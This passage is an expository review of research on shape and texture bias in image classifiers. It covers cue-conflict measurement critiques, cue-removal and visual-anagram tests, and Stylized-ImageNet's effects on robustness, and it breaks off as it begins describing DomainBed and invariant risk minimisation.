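Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network's shape bias score can rise merely because the network gets worse at recognising texture. In their example, a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network with 80% and 20%, although the second recognises ten times as many shapes.

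A network can have a higher shape bias while giving hardly any more shape answers. Hermann and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 to detect how far a picture had been rotated, and then gave it new final layers for ImageNet's classes. Its shape bias was 32.3%, ten points higher than that of a comparable network with ordinary training. It gave the shape answer for 14.2% of images, against 13.5% for the ordinary network, and the texture answer for 29.8%, against 48.2%. The fall in texture answers accounts for nearly all of the difference in shape bias. By contrast, when the same team reached a shape bias of 62.2% with altered pictures, the number of shape answers more than tripled.

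Kim and colleagues also object to limiting the answers to 16 categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, removing "rabbit" from the list changes its answer to "cat". They tested a range of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on the conflict images. With the full list of classes, the networks' top-ranked class matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Under the formula, these averages give a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted list. Restricting the list still makes sense when comparing networks with people, who also had only 16 icons to choose from.

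The human score is also flawed as a measure of preference, because it may partly reflect people's difficulty in identifying the textures. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images. Participants got the shape right 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time. Their agreement with one another was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

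As a rough illustration, suppose a viewer with no preference for shape or texture recognises the shape in 78% of images and the texture in 42%, independently, and picks one at random when they recognise both. The share of shape answers is then 0.78 × 0.58 + ½ × 0.78 × 0.42, or about 62%, and the share of texture answers is about 26%, which gives a shape bias of about 71%. The measured human figure of 95.9% is well above that, so people probably do favour shape, but 50% is the wrong baseline for judging how strongly.

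### Three objections to the stimuli

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to how the original team made and presented the images.

The texture cue also carries colour and pieces of shape. When the texture of chairs covers a boat, fragments of chairs remain visible, and a network that answers "chair" may be responding to those fragments. Kim and colleagues found related evidence across many networks. The classes whose shapes networks recognised well in conflict images tended to be those they recognised well from edges, but not those they recognised well from silhouettes. Performance on the texture cue was also partly related to performance on shape.

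Texture also covers the whole image, including what used to be a white background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A convolutional network pools evidence from every position, so the texture contributes more evidence. Geirhos and colleagues had run a control experiment with texture-filled silhouettes on a white background. People still favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues later removed the background texture from conflict images and tested 86 networks in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). Shape bias rose substantially across the networks, by about as much as it does with training on stylised pictures. This objection is therefore well supported, and the background may account for a good part of the original gap between people and networks.

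The last objection is that the 16 icons people clicked were simple silhouettes, which may have led undecided viewers to match the shape. This could have raised the human score but can't have affected the networks, which had no icons. Repeating the experiment with written names instead of icons would test the objection.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues used ordinary photographs instead of cue-conflict images, weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. They weakened texture by smoothing out fine detail while preserving strong edges. They disturbed the overall shape by cutting the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape, meaning contours and small parts such as an ear or a handle. They removed colour by converting the picture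 to greyscale.

The experiment used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and tested 20 people as well as the networks. The people chose from written names this time. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| | Overall shape shuffled (3 × 3) | Local shape shuffled (6 × 6) | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
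| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| Swin transformer | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

With basic training, ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy after smoothing but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape and that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture. Modern training of the same architecture more than doubled the share of accuracy kept after the shuffle, which agrees with Hermann and colleagues' earlier findings on training. But EfficientNet, despite its modern training, did no better than ResNet-50 with basic training.

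The 80% and 28% figures are not directly comparable because the two treatments differ in strength. In the team's measurements on ImageNet photographs, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture signal, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape signal. Stronger smoothing would probably have reduced the network's performance further. But it would also have blurred the edges, so no setting removes all the texture without affecting anything else.

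Comparing people with networks on the same altered pictures avoids this difficulty. Smoothing reduced people's accuracy by 2% and the basic ResNet-50's by about 20%. On this evidence, the network depends on fine texture more than people do, even if it depends more on local shape than on fine texture.

The choice of photographs also matters, because most were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. They probably contained several good cues, so losing one did little harm. When the team repeated the test over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after the finer shuffle. The shuffle still did more damage than smoothing in 88% of classes. The exceptions included zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, which can often be recognised from a small patch.

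Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that they can only weaken a cue. They also warn that shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could cause errors unrelated to shape. Some networks may also have had an advantage because their training included similar alterations, such as blanking out part of a picture.

### Scoring each cue separately

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, which shows shape and texture in separate images. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. A shape image has white contours on black. A texture image is made of rearranged patches cut from inside the object, so it contains none of the outline. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly, much better than they did with the conflict images.

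For each image, the score depends on where the correct class appears in the network's full ranking. First place earns 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The average over $N$ images is the network's sensitivity to that cue:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rank of the correct class for image $i$. If the correct class comes first, first, second and hundredth on four images, sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/4, or about 0.63. Plain accuracy would be 50%, with second and hundredth place counted as equally wrong. The benchmark also reports a preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities. This is again a ratio, but readers who have both sensitivities can check whether a change in it comes from better shape recognition or worse texture recognition.

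ResNet-50 shows almost no preference on this test. Texture accounts for 0.49 of its combined sensitivity to shape and texture, compared with 0.77 of its answers on conflict images. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained differently, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both cues, which suggests that sensitivity to one need not come at the expense of the other.

No image in the new test contains both cues, so the test cannot show which one a network would follow when they disagree. Shape sensitivity is measured on hourglasses and texture sensitivity on strawberries, so the measured preference partly reflects how hard each set of classes is. When Kim and colleagues added less distinctive classes, the results became mixed. The shape images are white contours on black, which bring back the difficulty that led the original team to abandon line drawings. Convolutional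 networks identified 46% of the shape images, far better than chance among 1,000 classes but less than the 63% they managed on textures. Kim and colleagues add that contours may not capture an object's three-dimensional form and that some impression of shape may remain in the texture images.

Kim and colleagues defend the benchmark partly on the grounds that it gives the results they expected. Training methods meant to encourage shape use raised shape preference on REFINED-BIAS, but less consistently on conflict images. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures slightly altered to cause errors, raised shape bias on conflict images but had no significant effect on REFINED-BIAS. Kim and colleagues count this against the conflict images because they see no reason for such training to improve shape recognition. That expectation could be wrong, so their argument needs independent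 support.

### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues provide some of that support with a test of whole-object shape that uses visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

An image generator produces the pairs by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by a text description. Doshi and colleagues had it make two predictions at every step, one that pushed the picture towards a wolf and one that pushed the rearranged picture towards an elephant. They put the second prediction back into the original order and added it to the first. The finished pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

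A network scores a point only if it classifies both pictures in a pair correctly. A network that uses only the pieces and ignores their arrangement will tend to give the same answer for both pictures and score no point. Guessing at random among the nine animals scores a point about 1.2% of the time. Unlike the shape-bias score, this score cannot rise just because a network has become worse at recognising texture.

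ResNet-50 got 16.7% of the 72 pairs right. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels got 23.6%, and SigLIP, a transformer of the same type and size trained on captioned images, got 77.8%. The two transformers are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76.4% and 75.0%, so an ordinary accuracy score does not reveal this difference. DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions, was also among the best networks, and the highest scores approached those of people.

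Across the 86 networks, the anagram score correlated with shape bias at 0.64. Training on stylised pictures and adversarial training both raised shape bias a good deal, but raised the anagram score little or not at all. This fits Kim and colleagues' suspicion that adversarial training makes networks look more shape-biased without improving their recognition of shape.

A network could recognise the animal from the small patterns that appear where two pieces meet. If this works, BagNets should do well, because they are convolutional networks that can use only areas of the picture at most 33 pixels across. They scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. Doshi and colleagues also restricted DINOv2 so that each patch in a given layer could exchange information only with its near neighbours. In the middle layers this greatly reduced the score, whereas blocking only the near neighbours made little difference,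 which suggests that the network combines information from distant parts of the picture.

Anagrams are also unusual images. They look like black paintings on a grey background, and all nine categories are animals. SigLIP was trained on pictures from the web, which probably included many paintings, while ImageNet has few, so some of the difference between the two transformers may reflect familiarity with the style. Unfamiliarity with it could also explain the low scores of networks trained on ImageNet. A useful control would show each network paintings in this style whose pieces fit only one animal.

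### Are these rival findings?

Some of the disagreement between Geirhos and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues comes from how they define texture. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere. It may contain small repeated shapes, so a picture of many bottles qualifies. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and they count contours as shape even when they belong to a small part of an object. A network that recognises bottles by their necks would therefore be classed as biased towards texture in the first experiment and as reliant on local shape in the second.

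The experiments also measure different properties, since a network's preference between two cues is separate from its dependence on one of them. A network that follows texture whenever it can and uses shape only when there is no texture would have a shape bias of zero on conflict images, yet it might lose no accuracy when texture is removed. Preference matters in new domains with misleading textures, such as animal prints on furniture, while dependence matters in those with hardly any texture, such as sketches.

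The teams also disagree less about causes than their papers' titles suggest. Burgert and colleagues reject the idea of an inherent bias, but Geirhos and colleagues had already written that the bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data".

*Position*, a 2026 paper on the evidence for texture bias, similarly argues that researchers have confused sensitivity to local contours with an understanding of global shape. Its experiments apply both the conflict and removal methods to the same simple, tightly controlled images, and standard convolutional networks consistently favour texture when it conflicts with global shape. The anagram scores also suggest that ResNet-50 makes little use of the overall arrangement of an object's parts. The 3-by-3 shuffle had seemed to show the same, since ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy, but people kept 97%. A large piece of a photograph often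 contains a whole head or wheel, so the object can be recognised without using its overall arrangement.

Convolutional networks with basic ImageNet training probably rely heavily on small-scale features, whether called texture or local shape, and make little use of an object's overall shape. Texture differs from a spurious correlation such as the grass behind a cow, because elephants have elephant skin wherever they are photographed. A network that relies on skin can therefore do well on photographs from many new places but fail on drawings.

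### Photographs, scans and satellite images

Which cues a network uses also depends on its subject matter. Burgert and colleagues repeated their removal test with ResNet-50 on five datasets each of ordinary photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. A network that guesses among two classes is right half the time, so they rescaled the results to make 0 mean guessing and 1 mean the accuracy on unaltered images:

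$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

On ordinary photographs, breaking up local shape did the most harm, while smoothing and removing colour did little harm. On medical images, removing colour caused a large drop in most datasets, which makes sense for skin lesions and stained tissue. Chest X-rays were an exception because they are already grey. Smoothing did moderate harm on blood cells and tissue but little on skin and retinas.

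Networks for satellite and aerial images depended most on texture. Fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above, so texture often defines the class. Smoothing may also have removed shape along with texture in these images, because a house or a tree can be only a few pixels wide.

A preference for shape is therefore not always a sign of good design. Training a satellite classifier to ignore texture could remove its most useful information. In medicine, the colour that helps a network at one hospital may differ at another for reasons unrelated to disease, such as the camera or the stain.

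### Newer models and the effect of prompts

Larger and more recent networks usually score higher on shape, though no discriminative network matches people on conflict images. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) report a shape score of about 60% for one large CLIP vision transformer and note that only classifiers built from image generators were known to reach human levels. In the removal test, CLIP was the network closest to people.

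The result for CLIP-type networks depends partly on how the tester gets a label from them. The 60% figure comes from zero-shot classification. Kim and colleagues fitted linear probes to three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Two of the three showed no clear preference for shape on conflict images, but all three favoured shape on REFINED-BIAS, as did all three sizes of DINOv2.

The transformer architecture does not seem to be the main reason for the improvement. In the removal test, the plain vision transformer had almost the same results as ResNet-50 with modern training. On the anagrams, the transformer trained on ImageNet's labels was much closer to ResNet-50 than to SigLIP.

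Gavrikov and colleagues tested multimodal chat models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision. When the models chose from a list of the 16 categories, their shape biases ranged from 53% to 74%. When they were asked for a short description instead, most gave similar results, although one fell to 38%. Many of these models receive images through a frozen CLIP-type network, so comparing the chat model with that network shows what the language model adds. In 11 such comparisons, the chat model's shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below that of its visual network to 7.4 points above it. Only four differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. Adding a language model therefore sometimes changes the balance between the cues, but does not reliably shift it towards shape.

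Robert Geirhos, who led the original experiment, co-wrote the paper. The team used the original images and formula and also reported how often a model's answer matched either cue, which supplies some of the information the ratio omits. The paper first appeared before the critiques by Burgert, Kim and their colleagues, and Geirhos and his original co-authors do not seem to have published a direct reply to either.

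Rewording the question can also change a chat model's preference. Compared with a neutral question, asking for the texture usually lowered shape bias, but asking for the shape often made little difference. Gavrikov and colleagues then had a language model write, score and repeatedly improve new prompts. With these prompts, the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1, an open chat model, ranged from 49% to 72%, while the share of images for which it named one of the two cues changed little. In the original control experiment, telling people to ignore shape lowered their shape bias by a similar amount, from 96% to about 70%. The prompts were developed and tested on the same conflict images, so they may have less effect on other images.

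## Stylized-ImageNet: does training against texture help on new data?

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that convolutional networks rely on texture because texture alone is enough to label most of ImageNet's photographs. To test this, they built Stylized-ImageNet, a training set in which texture alone is not enough. They repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a random painting and kept its label. A repainted lemur keeps its outline, but brushstrokes replace its fur, and these differ from one lemur to the next. A network trained on these images has to recognise lemurs some other way. If relying on texture also explains why networks fail on noisy or unfamiliar images, this training should make them fail less.

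### How to repaint a million photographs

The styles came from a collection of 79,434 paintings. The team used a fast form of style transfer called adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN). A pretrained network converts the photograph and the painting into feature maps, each of which records how strongly some visual pattern appears at each position. AdaIN then replaces every value $x$ in one of the photograph's maps with

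$$x' = \sigma_{\text{painting}}\,\frac{x-\mu_{\text{photo}}}{\sigma_{\text{photo}}} + \mu_{\text{painting}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that map. High values stay where they were, which preserves the photograph's layout, but the map as a whole now has the painting's statistics, which carry its style. A second network turns the adjusted maps back into a picture.

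The cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias were made with a slower method than AdaIN, so a network can't raise its score just by getting used to the marks AdaIN leaves.

### Small patches are no longer enough

The team trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and three BagNets, which can use only small patches. The table gives their top-5 accuracy.

| Network | ImageNet, tested on ImageNet | ImageNet, tested on stylised | Stylised, tested on stylised | Stylised, tested on ImageNet |
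|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

A ResNet-50 trained on photographs reached only 16.4% accuracy on stylised images, while one trained on stylised images reached 82.6% on photographs. This fits the idea that shape is informative in both domains and texture only in photographs. But photographs were not a new domain for the second network, because Geirhos and colleagues started its stylised training from a network already trained on ImageNet, which gave better results. Some of its accuracy on photographs may therefore be left over from the first round of training.

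In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built the BagNets by modifying ResNet-50. A BagNet scores each image patch separately for every class and averages the scores, so it ignores how the patches are arranged. It can use clues that have little to do with the object. One BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera.

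Stylisation reduced accuracy more for BagNets than for a network that uses the whole image, as expected if stylisation removes local cues. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches had an accuracy of 70.0% when trained and tested on ImageNet, but 10.0% when trained and tested on stylised images. ResNet-50 lost only 14 points. However, the 33-pixel BagNet got 48.9% on stylised images, where guessing would get 0.5%. A patch of that size can contain an eye or a beak, so stylisation weakens local cues without removing them all.

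### Gains and costs

Training on stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, close to the human level in many categories. It also lowered top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 60.18%. Training on stylised and ordinary ImageNet images together brought accuracy back up to 74.59%. Fine-tuning this network on ImageNet alone then raised it to 76.72%, slightly better than ordinary training.

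Geirhos and colleagues also built object detectors on the networks, which draw a box around each object as well as naming it. Replacing the ordinary network with the fine-tuned one raised average precision from 70.7% to 75.1% on Pascal VOC and from 52.3% to 55.2% on MS COCO, two standard detection benchmarks. They found this intuitive, since the boxes follow the objects' outlines. But the network trained only on stylised images, which had the 81% shape bias, scored 70.6% and 51.9%, no better than the ordinary one.

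There is also reason to doubt that the fine-tuned network relied much on shape. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested it on stylised images from 16 categories. It got 91.0% right before fine-tuning and 45.0% after, compared with 37.1% for an ordinary network, so fine-tuning had removed most of the gain from training on stylised images. The fine-tuned network had also trained for much longer than the ordinary one, which could itself explain a gain of 0.6 points on ImageNet.

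The results on distorted images were more striking. The network trained only on stylised images beat the ordinary one on every distortion the team tried except blur, including added noise and reduced contrast, although it had never trained on any of them. To explain the exception, the team suggested that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges.

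Geirhos and colleagues also tested their networks on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 artificial corruptions that measures a network's error relative to AlexNet's, so lower scores are better. Ordinary training scored 76.7 and joint training 69.3, with improvements on 13 of the 15 corruptions. Training on stylised images alone scored 77.3, slightly worse than ordinary training. It reduced errors on the three kinds of noise by 8 to 11 points, but raised those on defocus blur from 74.7 to 88.8 and those on brightness changes from 56.6 to 79.0. Part of the reason is that this network was much less accurate even on uncorrupted images.

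### Does shape bias cause the robustness?

Geirhos and colleagues credited the improvement to shape. Noise, rain and snow disturb texture, they argued, but leave an object's shape fairly stable, and people, who rely on shape, cope well with distorted images. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training on stylised images raises shape bias.
2. Training on stylised images also raises robustness to distortions.
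3. Therefore, a higher shape bias makes a network more robust.

Stylised training could increase shape bias and robustness separately, so it does not follow that shape bias causes the robustness. Developers often make networks more robust by altering the training images, and repainting them is one such alteration. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need a network that gains shape bias without stylisation, or one that gains robustness with little shape bias.

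Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, built both. They worked mainly with 20 ImageNet classes and a small network, ResNet-18. To raise shape bias without stylisation, they trained the network on edge maps (white outlines on black). They also repainted the edge maps, and in one version blended each repainted map equally with the original photograph. They then trained all the networks on ordinary photographs too, and the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images.

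The table counts shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images. The shape-bias column applies the usual ratio to these counts.

| Training images, besides photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
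| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as the ordinary network but was slightly less robust. The network trained on blended images was the most robust, though it gave fewer shape answers than any other except the ordinary network. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation improves robustness because it varies the training images, and that shape bias is a by-product.

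They describe edge maps as producing a stronger shape bias than stylised photographs. Edge maps did produce more shape answers, but stylised photographs produced a higher ratio of shape to texture answers, because the network trained on them gave almost no texture answers. The main conclusion holds by both measures. Edge maps raised shape bias well above the ordinary network's without improving robustness, and blended images produced less shape bias than stylised photographs but at least as much robustness. The pattern was similar with larger networks, although in one compact network the blended images did slightly worse than stylised photographs.

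The network in this experiment may have learned to handle edge maps as a separate kind of picture, without learning to find shapes in photographs. Edge maps also had little influence in the second stage of training, where the team gave them a hundredth of the weight of photographs to protect accuracy. So the experiment shows that a higher shape-bias score is not enough for robustness, but it doesn't show whether a better way of learning shape would help.

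The team also adjusted only the scale and offset settings of the ordinary network's normalisation layers, using blurred training images. Its accuracy on blurred photographs rose from 43% to 77%. The filters had not changed, so the network must already have had features that survive blur but given them too little weight. This isn't domain generalisation, because the network was trained on the same distortion it was tested on.

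### The same pictures with different labels

Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, used pairs of ImageNet photographs instead of paintings, putting the texture of one on the shape of the other. They trained one network to give the class of the shape, another the class of the texture, and a third a mixture of the two:

$$\tilde{y} = \gamma\, y_{\text{shape}} + (1-\gamma)\, y_{\text{texture}}$$

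With $\gamma = 0.8$, a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon counts as 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. All three networks also trained on ordinary photographs.

Gavrikov and Keuper later tested all three versions of ResNet-50.

| Labels on the mixed images | Shape bias | ImageNet | Corrupted images | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixed images | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| Texture | 20% | 75.3% | 41.8% | 24.3% |
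| Shape | 28% | 76.2% | 47.6% | 27.9% |
| Both | 26% | 76.9% | 48.3% | 28.4% |

These results complicate Mummadi and colleagues' conclusion. The network with texture labels gained almost nothing, although it was trained on the same kind of images as the others. Networks improved only when the label at least partly followed the shape, which suggests that variety in the training images is not all that matters.

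This does not support the original causal claim, because the shape-bias score rose by only a few points. (It may have risen so little because Li and colleagues kept separate normalisation layers for photographs and mixed images and tested with only the photograph layers.) The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet alone had a shape bias of 81% but got 39.8% on the same corrupted images. Plausibly, networks become more robust when they learn that an object keeps its label while its surface changes, as it does under noise or frost. Such training usually raises shape bias, but a network can learn this and still prefer texture when shape and texture conflict.

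Only training with both labels improved ImageNet accuracy. To check whether longer training could explain this, Li and colleagues doubled the training time of an ordinary ResNet-101. That gave no improvement, whereas using both labels added a full percentage point. A lemon and an orange are hard to tell apart by shape alone, so a network that learns to ignore texture loses useful information.

### Comparing 48 networks

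Gavrikov and Keuper looked for a general relationship between shape bias and performance across 48 versions of ResNet-50, all trained only on ImageNet but by different methods. Networks with a higher shape bias had lower accuracy on ImageNet. Shape bias had no general link with accuracy on corrupted images. It had a moderate link with accuracy on drawings, paintings and other depictions of objects, provided the networks had not undergone adversarial training. Among adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias near 50% did best on such depictions, and those with a higher bias did worse.

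One network with a modern training recipe had a shape bias of only 17%. It scored 50.0% on corrupted images, about ten points more than the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet alone, and slightly more on artistic depictions (41.6% against 40.2%). General improvements in training can therefore help as much as training specifically against texture bias, even on images with unfamiliar textures.

This kind of comparison cannot rule out a causal effect, because the training methods differ in many ways at once and another difference could hide a benefit from shape. Gavrikov and Keuper say that they can neither prove nor reject causation. Their results still show that shape bias is a poor predictor of which network will be more robust. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar view from networks trained with different image alterations.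 It reports that a higher shape bias usually came with better results on changes of style and worse results on noise. Training on Stylized-ImageNet had improved results on noise, so the effect of shape bias seems to depend on how a network acquired it.

### Blur, and a training schedule modelled on infancy

Blur was the main exception in the original experiment, and Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, found the same weakness without using paintings. They trained one ResNet-50 for shape, on photographs mixed with outline-like versions, and another for texture, on photographs mixed with shuffled ones. Over 15 corruptions, the shape-trained network averaged 45.6% and the texture-trained network 41.3%. The shape-trained network did much better on noise, snow and frost, but the texture-trained network did better on all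 four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which warps the image. On zoom blur it scored 50.8%, against 44.2% for the shape-trained network. The comparison didn't include a network with ordinary training, so it doesn't show whether either kind of training helped.

Qiu and colleagues also found that whether shape or texture is the better cue depends on the object. Networks that saw only texture identified more animals than networks that saw only shape (74% against 69%), but fewer man-made objects (62% against 71%). On corrupted images, the texture networks were still slightly better on animals (28% against 25%), but much worse on man-made objects (19% against 34%).

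They explain the blur results by saying that blur and warping damage shape more than texture. This is odd for blur, since it removes fine detail first and people can recognise quite blurry objects. The explanation makes more sense if the network had learned shape as sharp outlines, which blur destroys.

A newer training method supports this explanation. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, start from the fact that babies see poorly. They collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and altered the training images to match, so that the network begins with blurry, washed-out, nearly colourless pictures and ends with normal ones. Blur and colour are simple to adjust. For contrast, they break each image down into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and at age $t$ in months delete any whose power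 is below

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

$P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern, and $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. $\beta$ sets the threshold at birth, and $\lambda$ controls how fast it falls. If $C_t$ is 0 at birth and $\beta$ is 0.0001, the newborn stage deletes every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. Once $C_t$ reaches 1, the threshold is zero and no patterns are deleted.

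Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million photographs from another collection, ecoset. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the developmental schedule raised these to 70% and 65.0%, so a higher shape bias need not reduce accuracy. A second version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost about four points of accuracy. A third, which the team chose for its shape bias, reached a shape bias of 90%.

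The second version was also about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under severe noise, blur and bad weather, and more robust to adversarial attacks. Unlike the network trained on stylised images, it combined a high shape bias with good results on blur, so networks that use shape are not necessarily weak on blur.

These are the strongest results in favour of the original claim, but they have the same gap, because one treatment again changed both shape bias and robustness. The network had trained on blurred images, so blur was not new to it. Learning to do without weak patterns could also help directly against noise, regardless of the network's preference for shape. The team's tests of the separate parts of the schedule give mixed evidence. Contrast alone raised shape bias to 73% and improved robustness the most, as expected if shape bias causes robustness. Blur alone raised shape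 bias only to 41%, yet it helped against several kinds of blur.

The order of the images also mattered, as the network ended with a lower shape bias when the team used the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order. This comparison tests the causal claim better than any of the experiments above, because the two networks are trained on the same range of alterations but differ in shape bias. If the network trained in the normal order is also more robust to corruptions that neither was trained on, variety in the images cannot explain the difference.

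### Which new data benefit

The answer to whether training against texture helps depends on the new data. Gavrikov and Keuper's tests of the original networks cover several kinds.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Stylised only | Both | Both, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs collected like ImageNet's | 63.1% | 48.6% | 62.4% | 64.7% |
| Corrupted photographs | 41.1% | 39.8% | 46.9% | 43.6% |
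| Paintings, cartoons, toys and similar | 36.2% | 40.2% | 41.6% | 38.9% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 30.1% | 29.7% | 26.9% |

Stylised training helps most clearly on sketches and artistic depictions, where all three networks that had it beat the ordinary one, even the network that was 16 points worse on ImageNet. Adding stylised images to ordinary ones also helps with noise and bad weather, although other ways of varying the training images can help as much or more. On new photographs of the familiar kind, stylised images help little or not at all, and training on them alone seriously harms performance.

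None of these tests isolates the effect of a misleading background, such as the beach behind a cow. Stylising a photograph changes the texture of the grass or sand but leaves the layout of the scene, which a network can still use. Lu and colleagues ran a similar test, using pictures in which the elements of a scene form a hidden shape. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images identified the shape in 14.3% of the pictures, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 36.2% for the most shape-biased version of their own network. The stylised network's internal representations still grouped the pictures mainly by scene.

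## DomainBed: do special training methods beat ordinary training?

Stylized-ImageNet targets one known weakness, the reliance on texture. Much research on domain generalisation seeks a broader training method, one that learns which features are reliable by comparing several domains. By 2020 there were dozens of such methods, but their inventors had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and amounts of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a public testbed, DomainBed, and ran fourteen methods in it under the same conditions. Ordinary training did about as well as the best of the others.

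### Leaving one domain out

DomainBed tests a method by training on all but one of a dataset's domains and measuring accuracy on the one left out. It repeats this for each domain and averages the results. One of its datasets, PACS, has four domains. With ordinary training, accuracy is 97.2% on photographs, 84.7% on art, 80.8% on cartoons and 79.3% on sketches, for an average of 85.5%. Each domain's figure comes from a different network, so the average describes the training method rather than any single network.

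| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | three links between colour and label | 2 | 70,000 | 51.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | digits turned by 0 to 75 degrees, in six steps | 10 | 70,000 | 98.0% |
| VLCS | four collections of photographs | 5 | 10,729 | 77.5% |
| PACS | photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 7 | 9,991 | 85.5% |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 65 | 15,588 | 66.5% |
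| Terra Incognita | wildlife cameras at four locations | 10 | 24,788 | 46.1% |
| DomainNet | six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 345 | 586,575 | 40.9% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times and give a standard error for each score. For ordinary training on PACS, the standard error is 0.2 points. It measures chance variation in training and tuning, but does not measure how much the score would change with a fifth style of picture.

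### Invariant risk minimisation

The four main families of method differ in what they assume about the unseen domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), by Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain. Formally, a single classifier built on those features should be the best possible one in all the training domains at once. Searching for such features directly is too hard, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

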